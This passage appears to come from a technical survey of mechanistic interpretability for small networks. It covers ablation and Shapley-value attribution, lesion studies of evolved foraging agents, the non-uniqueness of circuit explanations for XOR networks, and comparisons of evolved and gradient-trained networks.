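Predicting the internal values takes little work, since the analyst already has the table, but a correct prediction doesn't show that the network uses those values. Suppose the counting network for XOR gains a third hidden unit that copies x₁ and has an outgoing weight of 0. An analyst who describes it as detecting the first input can predict its pre-activation perfectly, yet the unit plays no part in computing XOR. The zero weight makes that clear here. In a trained network, a neuron's effects may be small or may cancel out in later layers, so the analyst has to change something inside the network and run it again to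 test whether the neuron matters.

### Removing one neuron

Ablation, also called lesioning, means removing or freezing a neuron or connection to see what changes. The analyst has to put some number in place of the neuron's output, and the choice can change the result. The shortcut network that Rumelhart and colleagues trained on XOR has one hidden neuron, whose average output over the four inputs is 0.23. Freezing it at 0 and freezing it at 0.23 have different effects:

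| Inputs | Output of intact network | Hidden neuron frozen at 0 | Hidden neuron frozen at 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0, 1 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| 1, 0 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| 1, 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, freezing the neuron at 0 breaks one row and freezing it at its average breaks three. Freezing it at 0 shows what happens if the neuron never comes on. Freezing it at its average removes the information the neuron carries but keeps its average effect on the output, which here is just enough to break two more rows. Resampling, a third option, gives the neuron the output it had on some other input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that zero ablation and resampling disagreed completely about the same neurons in language models. An ablation result therefore means little unless the analyst states the replacement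 value used.

Single ablations also mislead when neurons are redundant. If we add a copy of the "both" unit to the counting network, with the same outgoing weight of −1, removing either copy changes no answers. Judging by single ablations, the network would seem not to need to detect "both", yet removing the two together turns XOR into OR. In the LessWrong network described earlier, deleting either of two duplicate neurons broke the network, so duplicates can look useless or indispensable depending on their outgoing weights.

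When several neurons share a code, ablating one has visible effects, but these suggest the wrong name for it. The idealised parity network has four hidden neurons, which turn on when at least one, two, three or four inputs are on, respectively. Removing the "at least two" neuron makes the network fail only on the seven patterns with two or four active inputs. An analyst who named the neuron after these failures would call it a detector of even numbers. But the neuron is also on when three inputs are on, and removing it does no harm there only because the other neurons still push the output above its threshold.

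### Averaging over combinations

Removing neurons in combinations exposes backups, but it produces a long list of results. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members, condenses the list into one number per neuron. Start with every neuron removed and put them back one at a time. A neuron's Shapley value is the average rise in the score when it returns, taken over all possible orders:

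value of neuron i = average of (score just after i returns − score just before)

The counting network with the extra copy has one "at least one" unit, A, and two "both" units, B and B′. The score is the number of correct rows. With all three units removed, the network always outputs 0 and gets two rows right.

| Order of return | Rise from A | Rise from B | Rise from B′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, B′ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
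| A, B′, B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, B′ | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, B′, A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B′, A, B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B′, B, A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1.67** | **0.17** | **0.17** |

Single ablation gives 2, 0 and 0. Both copies have nonzero Shapley values, and the values for all three neurons add up to 2, the difference between the scores of the intact and fully ablated networks. Interchangeable neurons always receive equal values, and a neuron that never changes the score receives 0.

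To find out that B and B′ are copies, the analyst has to compare pairs and notice that removing B matters only when B′ is already gone. The averages aren't enough, because two unrelated neurons with small effects could have the same values.

The number of combinations doubles with each added neuron or connection. A computer can run all 1,024 combinations for ten neurons, but 100 connections have about 10³⁰, so researchers sample random orders instead.

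### Lesion studies of evolved agents

For more than two decades, researchers have tested these methods on evolved networks that control simulated animals. Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (2001), in *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, placed agents on a walled grid with poison scattered everywhere and food in one corner. Each agent could sense only its own cell and the three cells ahead, though some could also sense their position. A network of 15 to 50 on-or-off neurons, with feedback connections, controlled each agent's movements. Evolution ran for 10,000 to 30,000 generations of 100 agents.

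The best agents switched between exploring, in which they walked in straight lines and ignored anything to the side, and grazing, in which they turned towards nearby items and stayed in a small area. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues froze neurons one by one and found that a single "command neuron" controlled the switch. Holding this neuron on made an agent explore wherever the agent was, and holding it off made the agent graze.

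In one agent, they also froze each neuron between input and output at its average activity, one at a time. Only freezing the command neuron significantly reduced the agent's score. The agent still needs the other neurons, which together supply the fluctuating input that eventually turns the command neuron back on after a meal. They also give other neurons a constant input, much like a bias, which remains when they are frozen at their average. Not every agent had a command neuron. Agents that evolved with food in the middle of the arena also switched between modes, but no single neuron was responsible.

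Keinan and colleagues introduced Shapley values to this kind of problem in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, calling the method multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) extends it to foraging agents with up to 100 neural elements. A related method, in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, chooses the neuron contributions that best predict the results of multiple lesions. On evolved agents, its predictions were significantly better than those based on single lesions. Predicting lesion results is a good test of any contribution score, because the analyst can check the predictions on combinations of lesions that were not used to calculate the score.

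In *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*, Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin used the method to find one mechanism inside a network. Their agents had to stand still on food for a fixed number of steps and close their mouths on the last one. To isolate the counting, they disrupted connections only while the agent stood on food, and scored only how often it ate. In an agent that waited seven steps, the connections that mattered involved just four of the network's ten neurons.

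One of these, neuron 7, keeps 43% of its voltage from each step to the next. Its voltage builds from the third step and crosses the firing threshold on the sixth, which makes the agent close its mouth on the seventh. Evolution can therefore produce a magnitude code, although this one tracks elapsed steps rather than active inputs.

The researchers then left the neurons in place and removed only the carry-over. Carry-over changed neuron 7's firing on only about 3% of the steps in the agent's life, yet it contributed more to performance there than in any other neuron. In neurons 5 and 8, it changed the firing far more often but contributed little, so the size of an intervention's effect on a neuron is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour.

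Single ablation can give misleading results, as Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) found in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*. They evolved a small network, with 12 inputs and six possible actions, to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person. Cutting the connection from neuron 0 back to itself did more damage than any other single lesion, yet removing neuron 0 altogether, including that connection and ten others, did no damage.

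Tracing the activity explained the paradox. Neuron 0 is the output for "no action", and the agent takes whichever action has the most active output. One input excites neuron 0, and the neuron's negative connection to itself limits its activity. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 is the most active output too often and the agent freezes. If the analyst also cuts the connection from that input, or removes neuron 0 entirely, the agent no longer selects "no action" and plays normally.

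Shapley analysis with 1,000 sampled orders ranked neuron 0 as the most important. It gave a high positive value to the self-connection and a negative value to the connection from the exciting input, which single ablation had rated as unimportant. Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single lesion disturbed the correlations between neurons. Those measurements agreed with the single-ablation ranking, so using them as a cross-check would have made an analyst more confident in the wrong ranking.

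The Shapley values only showed where to look. The explanation came from following the signals through neuron 0, and Fakhar and Hilgetag stress that the values measure how much an element contributes, not what it computes. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) has since adapted the method to networks that output thousands of pixels or words, where the same limit applies.

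### Replacing a neuron with its claimed rule

If an analyst is right about what a neuron does, a program that follows the claimed rule should be able to replace the neuron. In an agent with no position sensor, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues replaced the command neuron with such a program. Under their rule, the neuron always turns off after the agent eats. On each later step, it turns back on with probability p if the agent senses a wall and with probability q otherwise.

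When the researchers replaced the neuron with the rule and left the rest of the network unchanged, the best score was 0.39, compared with 0.42 for the intact agent. The rule captures most, but not all, of what the neuron contributes. The researchers attribute the gap of about 7% to further variation in the chance of switching.

The score of 0.39, however, comes from p = 0.8 and q = 0.1, the best values in a search, while the evolved neuron's own values were 0.51 and 0.08. The test is therefore stronger evidence for this kind of rule than for a precise description of the neuron. An analyst who wants a precise description should first set the parameters from the neuron's recorded activity, then compare the replacement's outputs with the neuron's at each step, as well as comparing scores.

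### Adding noise to the weights

Because a rule implies how accurate the weights need to be, an analyst can use it to predict which inputs will fail first when the weights are disturbed. Shrinking every weight by 11% and leaving the biases alone affects the two hand-built networks for (x XOR y) AND (z XOR w) differently. The modular network still gets all 16 patterns right. In the magnitude network, a sum of 5 falls to 4.45, which no longer reaches the second hidden unit's threshold of 4.5. As a result, the network wrongly outputs 1 on exactly two patterns, those with x and y both on and one of z and w on. An analyst can therefore identify the strategy from the pattern of errors, without any new inputs.

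Adding random noise to the weights can refute a claim that a network uses a positional code. With eight inputs and weights that double from 1 to 128, the hardest patterns to separate have sums of 128 and 127. Random errors of about 5% in each weight would typically change the gap between these sums by about 7, so the chance that they stay in the right order would be only slightly above 50%. If a network keeps its accuracy under that much noise, it can't depend on telling all 256 patterns apart.

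The reading of the counting neuron in the seven-step agent leads to an even more precise prediction. If the neuron's voltage starts at zero and it receives a constant input, then after one, two, three and four steps the voltage is 1, 1.43, 1.61 and 1.69 times that input. To fire on the fourth step and not the third, the neuron needs a threshold between the last two voltages, which are only 5% apart. Strengthening or weakening the input by more than 5% should therefore make the agent close its mouth at the wrong time, or not at all.

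Surviving noise is weaker evidence than failing in the predicted way, because many different rules are robust.

### Inputs outside the training range

The count and difference solutions to XOR agree on the whole truth table, but one extra input distinguishes them. Given 2 and 0, the ReLU count network computes 2 − 2 × ReLU(2 − 1) = 0, the same as when both inputs are 1. The difference network computes ReLU(2) + ReLU(−2) = 2.

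A network whose hidden neurons give both inputs equal weight receives the same pre-activations from (2, 0) as from (1, 1), so it must give the same output. Similarly, a network that uses only the difference between the inputs must give the same output for (2, 1) as for (1, 0). An output of 0 at (2, 0) could be a coincidence, so a careful analyst would try several points with the same sum, such as (1.5, 0.5) and (3, −1), and check that the output stays constant.

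Going further out separates networks that (2, 0) can't. The shortcut network that Rumelhart and colleagues built by hand counts the inputs that are on, and the one they trained counts those that are off:

| Inputs | ReLU count network | Difference network | Shortcut network, hand-built | Shortcut network, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 2, 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 3, 0 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 0.00 |

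At (3, 0), the hand-built network's count is large enough to outweigh its hidden unit, whose output can't exceed 1. In the trained network, each increase in input lowers the output further. If the analyst forgets to reflect the inputs as well, the two networks are mirror images only for inputs of 0 and 1.

XOR has no correct answer at (3, 0), and training never rewarded one, so the test is only whether the reading predicted the network's output. An arithmetic reading, such as "the total minus twice the excess over one", predicts an output for any input, but a logic-gate reading predicts nothing here until the analyst decides what AND means for an input of 3.

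Aharonov-Barki and colleagues ran the same test on a larger scale in their foraging experiments. The command neuron was quiet in the food zone and active elsewhere, both in agents with a position sensor and in agents without one. Its activity map looked much the same in both, so an analyst could have called it a place detector in either case. When the researchers moved the food, the map stayed where it was in agents with the sensor, which grazed in the old corner and saw their scores fall to nearly zero. The map moved with the food in agents without the sensor. These agents were remembering how recently they had eaten, which could be discovered only by testing them in a new environment.

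In another test environment, with no poison on the grid, the agents' performance dropped by 10%. Encounters with poison had been supplying part of the random input that timed the command neuron's return to activity, a dependence that the memory rule leaves out.

### Many explanations for one network

More than one reading of a network can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, introduced earlier, Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether interpretability researchers' criteria would single out one explanation of a network small enough for a computer to check every candidate. Their main example was the XOR network with 85 perfect circuits. They trained this network with a little random noise added to the 0s and 1s.

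In one of two searches, Méloux and colleagues looked first for a circuit and then for logic gates consistent with its neurons. They found 85 perfect circuits, which had roughly 45,500 valid interpretations altogether. A second example network had only 59 perfect circuits but 114,230 interpretations.

The other search started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. It used a stricter test, called an interchange intervention. An analyst runs the network on one input, saves the output of the candidate neurons, and substitutes it for their output in a run on a different input. The network's answer should change exactly as the algorithm's would after the same swap.

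Such swaps can show that the counting network's output unit is not an XOR gate. If we save the "both" unit's output of 1 from a run on (1, 1) and paste it into a run on (0, 0), the output unit receives 0 and 1, a combination that no ordinary input produces. An XOR gate would return 1, but the unit's pre-activation is 0 − 1 − 0.5 = −1.5, so the network outputs 0.

Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms this way. One computes OR and NAND and combines them with AND, the rule of the counting network's family. The other computes "A but not B" and "B but not A" and combines them with OR, the rule of the case network's family. Both matched the same trained network on every swap, at several locations, with 159 perfect matches in all. None of the criteria (perfect circuit accuracy, consistent gates and perfect agreement under interchange) identified a single explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*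 (2026) notes that the number of valid explanations in these experiments also grew dramatically with network size.

A blog post about the study, *Paper Spotlight*, condenses the conflict into a hand-built network with three hidden neurons. With the weights it gives, h₁ copies x₁, h₂ copies x₂, and h₃ comes on when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5. The output neuron's pre-activation is h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ − 0.5. Two imaginary students group these terms differently:

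| | Signals | Output neuron | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | h₁ − h₃ and h₂ − h₃ | their sum − 0.5 | OR of "x₁ but not x₂" and "x₂ but not x₁" |
| Bob | 1 − h₃ and h₁ + h₂ − h₃ | their sum − 1.5 | AND of NAND and OR |

Both are right on all four inputs. The two formulas are the same sum with its terms rearranged, so they give the same output for any state of the hidden neurons, and only the gate names conflict. The post's conclusion that the existence of a true mechanism is subjective therefore goes too far for this network. An interchange test on separate groups of neurons requires swapping one signal without disturbing the other, which is impossible here because each student uses h₃ in both signals.

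Testing an input outside the training range also helps here. At (2, 0), h₁ and h₃ are on and h₂ is off, so the pre-activation is 1 − 2 − 0.5 = −1.5 and the network outputs 0. If 2 counts as "on", then x₁ is on and x₂ is off, and both Alice's gates and Bob's predict 1. The rule "count the active copies and subtract two if the raw total exceeds 1.5" predicts 0. The students could fairly reply that they meant their gates only for 0s and 1s, in which case the extra input shows the limits of their readings.

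### How to respond to non-uniqueness

One response is to tighten the criteria, for instance by requiring a reading to predict the intact network's pre-activations. More interchange tests on the same inputs would not be enough, because both of Méloux and colleagues' algorithms already passed every such test. Extra assumptions about the form of the explanation may help more. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* studies directions that researchers add to a model's internal state to change its behaviour. It proves that behaviour alone can't identify a unique direction under realistic conditions, but that assumptions such as sparsity, or checks in several environments, can make the direction recoverable.

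Testing a network in several environments is a form of the out-of-range test, and it settles disputes by experiment. It can only distinguish rules that behave differently in at least one of the environments tested. It is also harder to use when inputs outside the training range have no clear meaning, as when the inputs are words instead of numbers.

Another response is to accept more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic standard under which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that some non-uniqueness is unavoidable because every interpretation depends on a chosen level of detail. Even a full copy of a circuit is technically an interpretation of it, though a useless one. Descriptions at different levels can be compatible, such as "this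 neuron computes OR" and a list of the neuron's weights.

This answer doesn't cover all of Méloux and colleagues' results, since they deliberately compared explanations at the same level. But it suggests that the choice between two readings matters in practice only if they predict different results for some intervention people care about. In that case, the analyst should run that intervention.

Follow-up work in 2026 suggests that the problem extends beyond toy networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studied Pythia, a family of open language models, in versions with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The same search algorithm found different circuits when the inputs varied, and these circuits looked specialised but were interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative subsets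 were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high, so whether an explanation is unique may depend on the question as well as the network.

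## How evolution and gradient descent shape the strategy

Nearly all weight-level readings so far are of gradient-trained networks, so it is hard to tell which features of their strategies come from the task and which from the training method. Evolved networks can be used for comparison, but most such comparisons change several things at once, such as the activation function, the range of the weights, the wiring, or the objective.

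### What each search can reach

Gradient descent changes all of a network's weights together, while a mutation usually changes only a few. Hintze and Adami (2022), in *Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer compared to backpropagation*, describe this as movement through a space with one axis for each weight. Gradient descent follows a smooth path that can run in any direction, while a genetic algorithm takes steps along one or a few axes. If the error surface is rugged, the two methods can arrive at different weights even when they start from the same ones.

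A genetic algorithm can also change a network's wiring and activation functions (*Maximizing adaptive power in neuroevolution*). GENITOR, an algorithm from 1990, stored each weight as a whole number from −127 to 127, a range wide enough for a positional code that weights seven inputs by powers of two. *Neuroevolution of Recurrent Architectures on Control Tasks* (Le Clei and Bellec, 2023) evolved the wiring of recurrent networks on 19 control tasks. In most cases the evolved networks did at least as well as gradient-trained ones with orders of magnitude fewer parameters, which should make them easier to read. The gradient-trained networks had a fixed size, though, so the difference in size may come from letting the wiring change.

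There are ways around some of gradient descent's limits. Surrogate gradient descent computes outputs with a hard threshold but calculates weight changes as if the threshold were a smooth curve. Rounding weights during training, as Primozic did with the binary adder, can push them towards a small set of values.

The two searches also act differently on a network that already works. The four-input magnitude network works if its weight from z to the first hidden unit is anywhere between 2.5 and 3.5. A genetic algorithm that scores only the answers gives 2.6 and 3 the same score, so an evolved weight may look less tidy than the rule behind it. Over time, mutation should still favour the middle of the range, because networks there leave more working offspring. If mutations have a standard deviation of 0.32, as in Hintze and Adami's experiments, a mutation to this weight breaks the network 11%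 of the time if the weight starts at 3 and 38% of the time if it starts at 2.6.

### Minimal XOR networks

In the master's thesis *Neuro-GOMEA* (Delft University of Technology, 2022), Everse tested which method could train the smallest networks on XOR and on parity with up to six inputs. Each network had one hidden layer and two outputs, one for the answer and one for its opposite. A run succeeded if the mean squared error over all inputs fell to 0.001 or less.

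Everse compared gradient descent with two evolutionary algorithms, GOMEA and BIPOP-CMA-ES. The best-performing version of GOMEA resamples one parameter at a time from values typical of the population and usually keeps the change only if the score improves. BIPOP-CMA-ES draws whole networks from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and stretches the distribution in the direction of recent improvements.

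The activation function made a large difference to gradient descent. These are its success rates on two-input XOR:

| Activation function | 2 hidden neurons | 3 hidden neurons | 5 hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, hidden layer only | 30.9% | 59.4% | 91.1% |
| Sigmoid, hidden layer only | 94.0% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Sigmoid, hidden and output layers | 66.2% | 94.0% | 99.6% |
| Threshold, hidden layer only | 1.5% | 8.0% | 30.4% |

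The success rates in the threshold row are above zero because gradient descent could still adjust the weights after the hidden layer. The hidden neurons kept their random starting weights, and a run succeeded if those weights happened to separate the inputs usefully. This is more likely with more hidden neurons. When the output neurons had thresholds too, gradient descent succeeded in at most 1% of runs, even with seven to nine hidden neurons.

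Both evolutionary algorithms solved two-input XOR with two ReLU neurons every time. Gradient descent did too when Everse restarted it from new random weights whenever the gradient was close to zero, and it also succeeded every time in both sigmoid set-ups. In this smallest case, evolution's advantage seems to be that a population contains many starting points, while an ordinary training run has only one.

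Restarts didn't close the gap on every larger task. On five-input parity with ReLU neurons, GOMEA did better than the other methods at most network sizes, although on three and four inputs it fell behind when the hidden layer was very small. Everse concludes that evolution can find smaller ReLU networks and that gradient descent can generally find smaller sigmoid ones. The activation function mattered at least as much as the search method. To succeed in 95% of runs on six-input parity, gradient descent needed 23 hidden ReLU neurons but only 10 or 11 sigmoid neurons.

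GOMEA's trouble with sigmoid networks came largely from their starting weights. When the weights are small, every output is close to 0.5 and the mean squared error is close to 0.25, whatever the details. Selection then has almost nothing to choose between. Everse made the starting range about 11 times wider, which put many neurons on the flat parts of the sigmoid, and GOMEA's success rates rose to roughly those of gradient descent with the original range. The same change made gradient descent worse, because the slope nearly vanishes there. (For BIPOP-CMA-ES the thesis is inconsistent. Its results section reports an improvement and its general discussion a decline.)

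The range of the starting weights could affect how an analyst should read the networks. A sigmoid network that evolved from large weights may consist of neurons that are nearly always on or off, so that logic gates describe it well, while one that gradient descent trained from small weights may rely more on graded values. This is a guess, because Everse measured success rates and didn't compare strategies. If it is right, the starting range would partly explain the difference in strategy.

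"Evolution" is also too broad a label for these results, because the two evolutionary algorithms performed differently. GOMEA did better with threshold units, and BIPOP-CMA-ES did better with sigmoid neurons and small starting weights. The methods also received unequal tuning and computing. Everse tuned the settings of gradient descent separately for each network size and left most evolutionary settings at their defaults, but GOMEA used far more computing, with an average of more than 16 minutes on a network with six inputs and six hidden neurons.

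### When no single input is strong enough

The range of permitted weights can change the strategy even when the algorithm stays the same. In *Adapting to time*, Habashy, Evans and colleagues (2024) evolved small spiking networks to compute XOR and five other logic functions. A spiking neuron adds up incoming pulses as a voltage, which gradually leaks away, and sends out its own pulse when the voltage passes a threshold, here 1.1 millivolts (mV). Both logical values arrived as short trains of pulses, for instance one pulse for "no" and two for "yes". In the simpler tasks, the number of output pulses gave the answer.

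In one condition, Habashy and colleagues limited the weights to between −1 and 1 mV. One pulse could then never make a neuron fire. Two pulses of 1 mV from the same input, a time T apart, produce a voltage of

v = 1 + e^(−T/τ)

where τ is the neuron's time constant, which is larger when the voltage leaks more slowly. This exceeds 1.1 only if T is less than about 2.3τ. Neurons in these networks had to combine several pulses, a mode the paper calls feature integration.

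In the other condition, weights could range from -2 to 2 mV, so a single pulse could be enough to make a neuron respond. Neurons often responded to one pulse from one input, and the networks used more negative weights to limit the extra activity. The paper calls this strategy feature selection, though networks with the wider range also used integration.

An ordinary threshold network would be affected even more. Suppose every hidden unit has a fixed bias of −1.1 and its weights can't exceed 1. A single active input gives it a pre-activation of at most −0.1, so no hidden unit responds to one input alone. The hidden layer's output is then the same for exactly one active input as for none, and a network without direct connections from input to output can't compute XOR. With a limit of 2, both the counting network and the case network become possible. The strategies an evolved network could have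 used therefore depend on the largest weight relative to the threshold, so identifying them requires the range of the biases as well as that of the weights.

Habashy and colleagues expected other search methods to give similar results but didn't test them. They also fixed every weight at 1 mV and evolved only the pulses' travel times and the time constants. These networks still solved all six logic problems, though someone reading only their weights would find the same number everywhere.

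### How information spreads through the network

Hintze and Adami compared evolution and gradient descent on the same architecture, which makes theirs one of the cleaner comparisons. The network had to classify blocks as large or small, left or right, and bright or dark. A block appeared for two consecutive steps out of four, either early, in the middle or late, so the eight kinds of block gave 24 sequences. The network had four inputs, a recurrent layer of 16 tanh neurons and one output for each kind of block. If a block appeared early, the network had to remember it until the end.

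The genetic algorithm and gradient descent each produced 50 networks with perfect performance. The genetic algorithm used populations of 100, gave each weight a 1% chance of mutating, and needed more than 2,000 generations. Gradient descent needed 5,000 passes through the data.

To follow the information, they measured transfer entropy, which is how much one neuron's current state helps to predict another neuron's next state:

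transfer from i to j = uncertainty about j's next state, given j's current state − the same uncertainty, given the current states of both j and i

Measuring information transfer only between pairs of neurons can miss the joint effect of several neurons. Suppose that neuron j's next state is the XOR of two neurons, a and b, which are on or off at random. If we know only the state of a, j's next state is still 50–50, so the transfer from a to j is zero. The same is true of b. But a and b together determine j's next state completely. Hintze and Adami therefore also measured transfer between groups of neurons.

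Small groups of neurons carried significantly more of the transfer in the evolved networks than in those trained by gradient descent. The distribution of weights was much the same under both methods, so a histogram of the weights would not have shown this difference. The evolved networks also tolerated changes to their weights better, as expected if mutation favours solutions that survive it.

Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about strategies. First, before measuring transfer entropy, Hintze and Adami converted each neuron's activity to 0 if it was below its median and 1 if it was above. This hides most of a magnitude code, since a neuron with five levels would appear to have two. Second, gradient descent reduced the squared error, while the genetic algorithm's score also depended on the number of correct classifications. Once the error was small, one more correct answer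 made a network about 1.5 times as likely to reproduce, which could explain part of the difference between the evolved and trained networks.

Networks trained by different methods can also behave differently in situations the task doesn't test. Midler and Vazquez used a genetic algorithm and gradient descent to train networks to balance a pole on a moving platform, and both methods produced networks that kept it upright for the maximum 1,000 steps in all 50 trials. They then gave the networks 10,000 random combinations of position, speed and angle. The distributions of the networks' responses differed significantly between the two methods, although the networks usually agreed on whether to push left or right. Many of those combinations may never occur while a competent network is in control, so training may have done little to constrain the networks' responses to them. On a second task, sorting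 items into nested categories, networks trained by either method learned the broad categories before the narrow ones, so the structure of the data seems to have mattered more there than the training method.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares evolved networks with networks trained by gradient descent. Each network draws one image. It receives a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole image. Plotting a hidden neuron's activity at every pixel also produces an image, so a person can see what that neuron contributes.

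The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A user saw 15 images, picked one or more as parents, and got a new set of mutated offspring. The algorithm, NEAT, started with small networks and added neurons and connections over the generations. Each neuron's activation function came from a list that included sine and Gaussian curves. One lineage produced an image of a nearly symmetric skull.

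Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as a standard layered network that performs exactly the same computation. They then used gradient descent to train the same architecture from random weights to reproduce the skull, which it did almost perfectly.

In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The gradient-trained network had irregular internal patterns that became symmetric only at the output. Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time and redrew the image. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the gradient-trained network, changing a weight distorted the image in ways that had no recognisable meaning.

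They call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network stores one idea, such as the pattern shared by both sides of a face, in several unconnected pieces. "Entangled" means things that should be independent affect one another. They hypothesise that networks trained towards a fixed objective, typically by gradient descent, tend to end up this way, and that this harms their ability to generalise and learn new things.

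Two of the XOR networks described earlier show how a weight sweep can detect fracture. XOR is symmetric, since swapping the inputs never changes the answer. The ReLU count network, s − 2·ReLU(s − 1), adds the inputs first, so everything after that sum is symmetric automatically. The difference network, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), handles the two positive cases separately. Changing one output weight in each has different effects:

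| Inputs | Both networks, unchanged | Count network, −2 changed to −1.5 | Difference network, weight of first neuron changed to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The count network gives a wrong answer for 1, 1 but still treats the two inputs alike, while the difference network no longer does. By this measure, only the difference network is fractured. Gradient descent appears to find both rules, and the count rule more often, so gradient descent on a fixed objective doesn't always produce fracture, at least in networks this small.

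### Objections to the skull comparison

The evidence is limited to the skull and two other Picbreeder images, which all gave the same general result. Kumar and colleagues chose which weight sweeps to print to show each method at its best, but they also released the full set and describe the printed ones as representative. They cite a systematic 2018 study by Huizinga and colleagues, which found that well-organised networks were common on Picbreeder.

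Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the gradient-trained network is just as orderly but spreads its features over combinations of neurons. They looked at the main combinations of activity and changed many weights at once in random directions. The evolved skull still varied in meaningful ways, but the gradient-trained one didn't. The disorder also appeared in networks that used only ReLUs, so the unusual activation functions can't be the whole explanation.

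Human selection is harder to rule out as the cause. Picbreeder users kept the mutated images they found interesting. A network whose mutations mostly produced noise would have had few appealing offspring, and its line would probably have died out. Selection therefore acted on how an image changes when the weights change, which is very nearly what a weight sweep measures. The gradient-trained network's objective only rewarded matching one picture, not producing good variations.

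The two networks also had different histories. The evolved one started small and produced a long series of simpler images along the way, and its wiring and activation functions evolved along with its weights. Gradient descent started with the finished architecture, with all its connections available, and had a single target. When Kumar and colleagues ran gradient descent on the original sparse wiring, it failed to reproduce the image. The choice of target favours the evolved network, because every Picbreeder image is by definition one that a network of that kind can draw.

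An experiment would need at least two more conditions to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the objective: evolution towards a fixed picture, and gradient descent without one. Kumar and colleagues note that there is no established method for the second. They expect evolution towards a fixed objective to produce fracture too, and write that the problem is "almost certainly not exclusive" to gradient descent. If they are right, the skull example is better evidence about objectives than about algorithms.

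Whatever the cause, the two skull networks, like the count and difference networks for XOR, reach the same outputs in different ways. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), a theoretical paper, describes fracture as a gap between equivalence under observation and equivalence under intervention. Two networks can produce the same outputs and still respond differently to an intervention.

Kumar and colleagues don't have enough evidence to extend the result to language models. In one of their examples, GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 instead of 9 for three chickens, two ducks and four geese in all three trials. The model could have separate mechanisms for counting different objects, or a single mechanism that some words disrupt. Finding out which would require looking inside the model.

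### Which differences come from the algorithm

Only some of these differences can be put down to the search itself:

| Difference | What else could explain it | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent can't train networks made entirely of threshold units | Nothing, since the slope is zero | Algorithm, combined with activation function |
| Evolution is more reliable on XOR with two ReLU neurons | A population has many starting points | Number of starts, since restarts remove the gap |
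| GOMEA fails on larger sigmoid networks | Small starting weights | Starting range, combined with algorithm |
| Spiking neurons combine pulses or respond to single ones | Nothing, since the algorithm was the same | Weight range |
| Evolved recurrent networks transfer information through smaller groups | A different score | Probably algorithm |
| Evolved skull varies in meaningful ways | Human selection, gradual growth, changing goals | Selection and history, at least as much as algorithm |

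These studies measured success rates, information flow or responses to changed weights, so they do not show how often evolution and gradient descent each arrive at a given rule, such as a count code or a pair of modules. A direct test would use one fixed architecture with sigmoid neurons, which both methods can train, and give both the same starting weights and error measure. The experimenter would run each method many times, put the solutions into standard form and count how many fall into each family. A third group, trained by gradient descent with random noise added to the weights, would help show whether any difference comes from the search method or from the robustness that mutation favors.

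## Whether modular wiring arises, and whether it makes networks easier to read

Small evolved networks rarely form modules, even when the task divides neatly in two. Researchers have tried two main ways to encourage modularity: modularly varying goals, which switch between tasks built from the same subtasks during evolution, and connection costs, which penalize the number or length of a network's connections. Connection costs have worked better so far. They may not make networks easier to read, however, because a tightly connected group of neurons doesn't necessarily perform a distinct function.

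### Switching between goals

Kashtan and Alon introduced modularly varying goals in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005) and tested them on two systems. In the first, logic circuits built from NAND gates had to compute functions such as two XORs joined by a final AND or OR. *Facilitated Variation*, a follow-up with the same kind of circuit, describes the method, in which a string of bits specifies how the gates connect and a circuit's score is the fraction of input combinations it gets right. With a fixed goal, the evolved circuits were not modular, even though the goal splits into two XORs and a final operation.

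The second system was a neural network with eight binary inputs, arranged like the pixels of a tiny retina, four on the left and four on the right. Eight of the 16 patterns on each side counted as an "object". The network had to output whether there was an object on both sides (AND) under one goal, and on at least one side (OR) under the other. In the switching condition, the goal changed every 20 generations.

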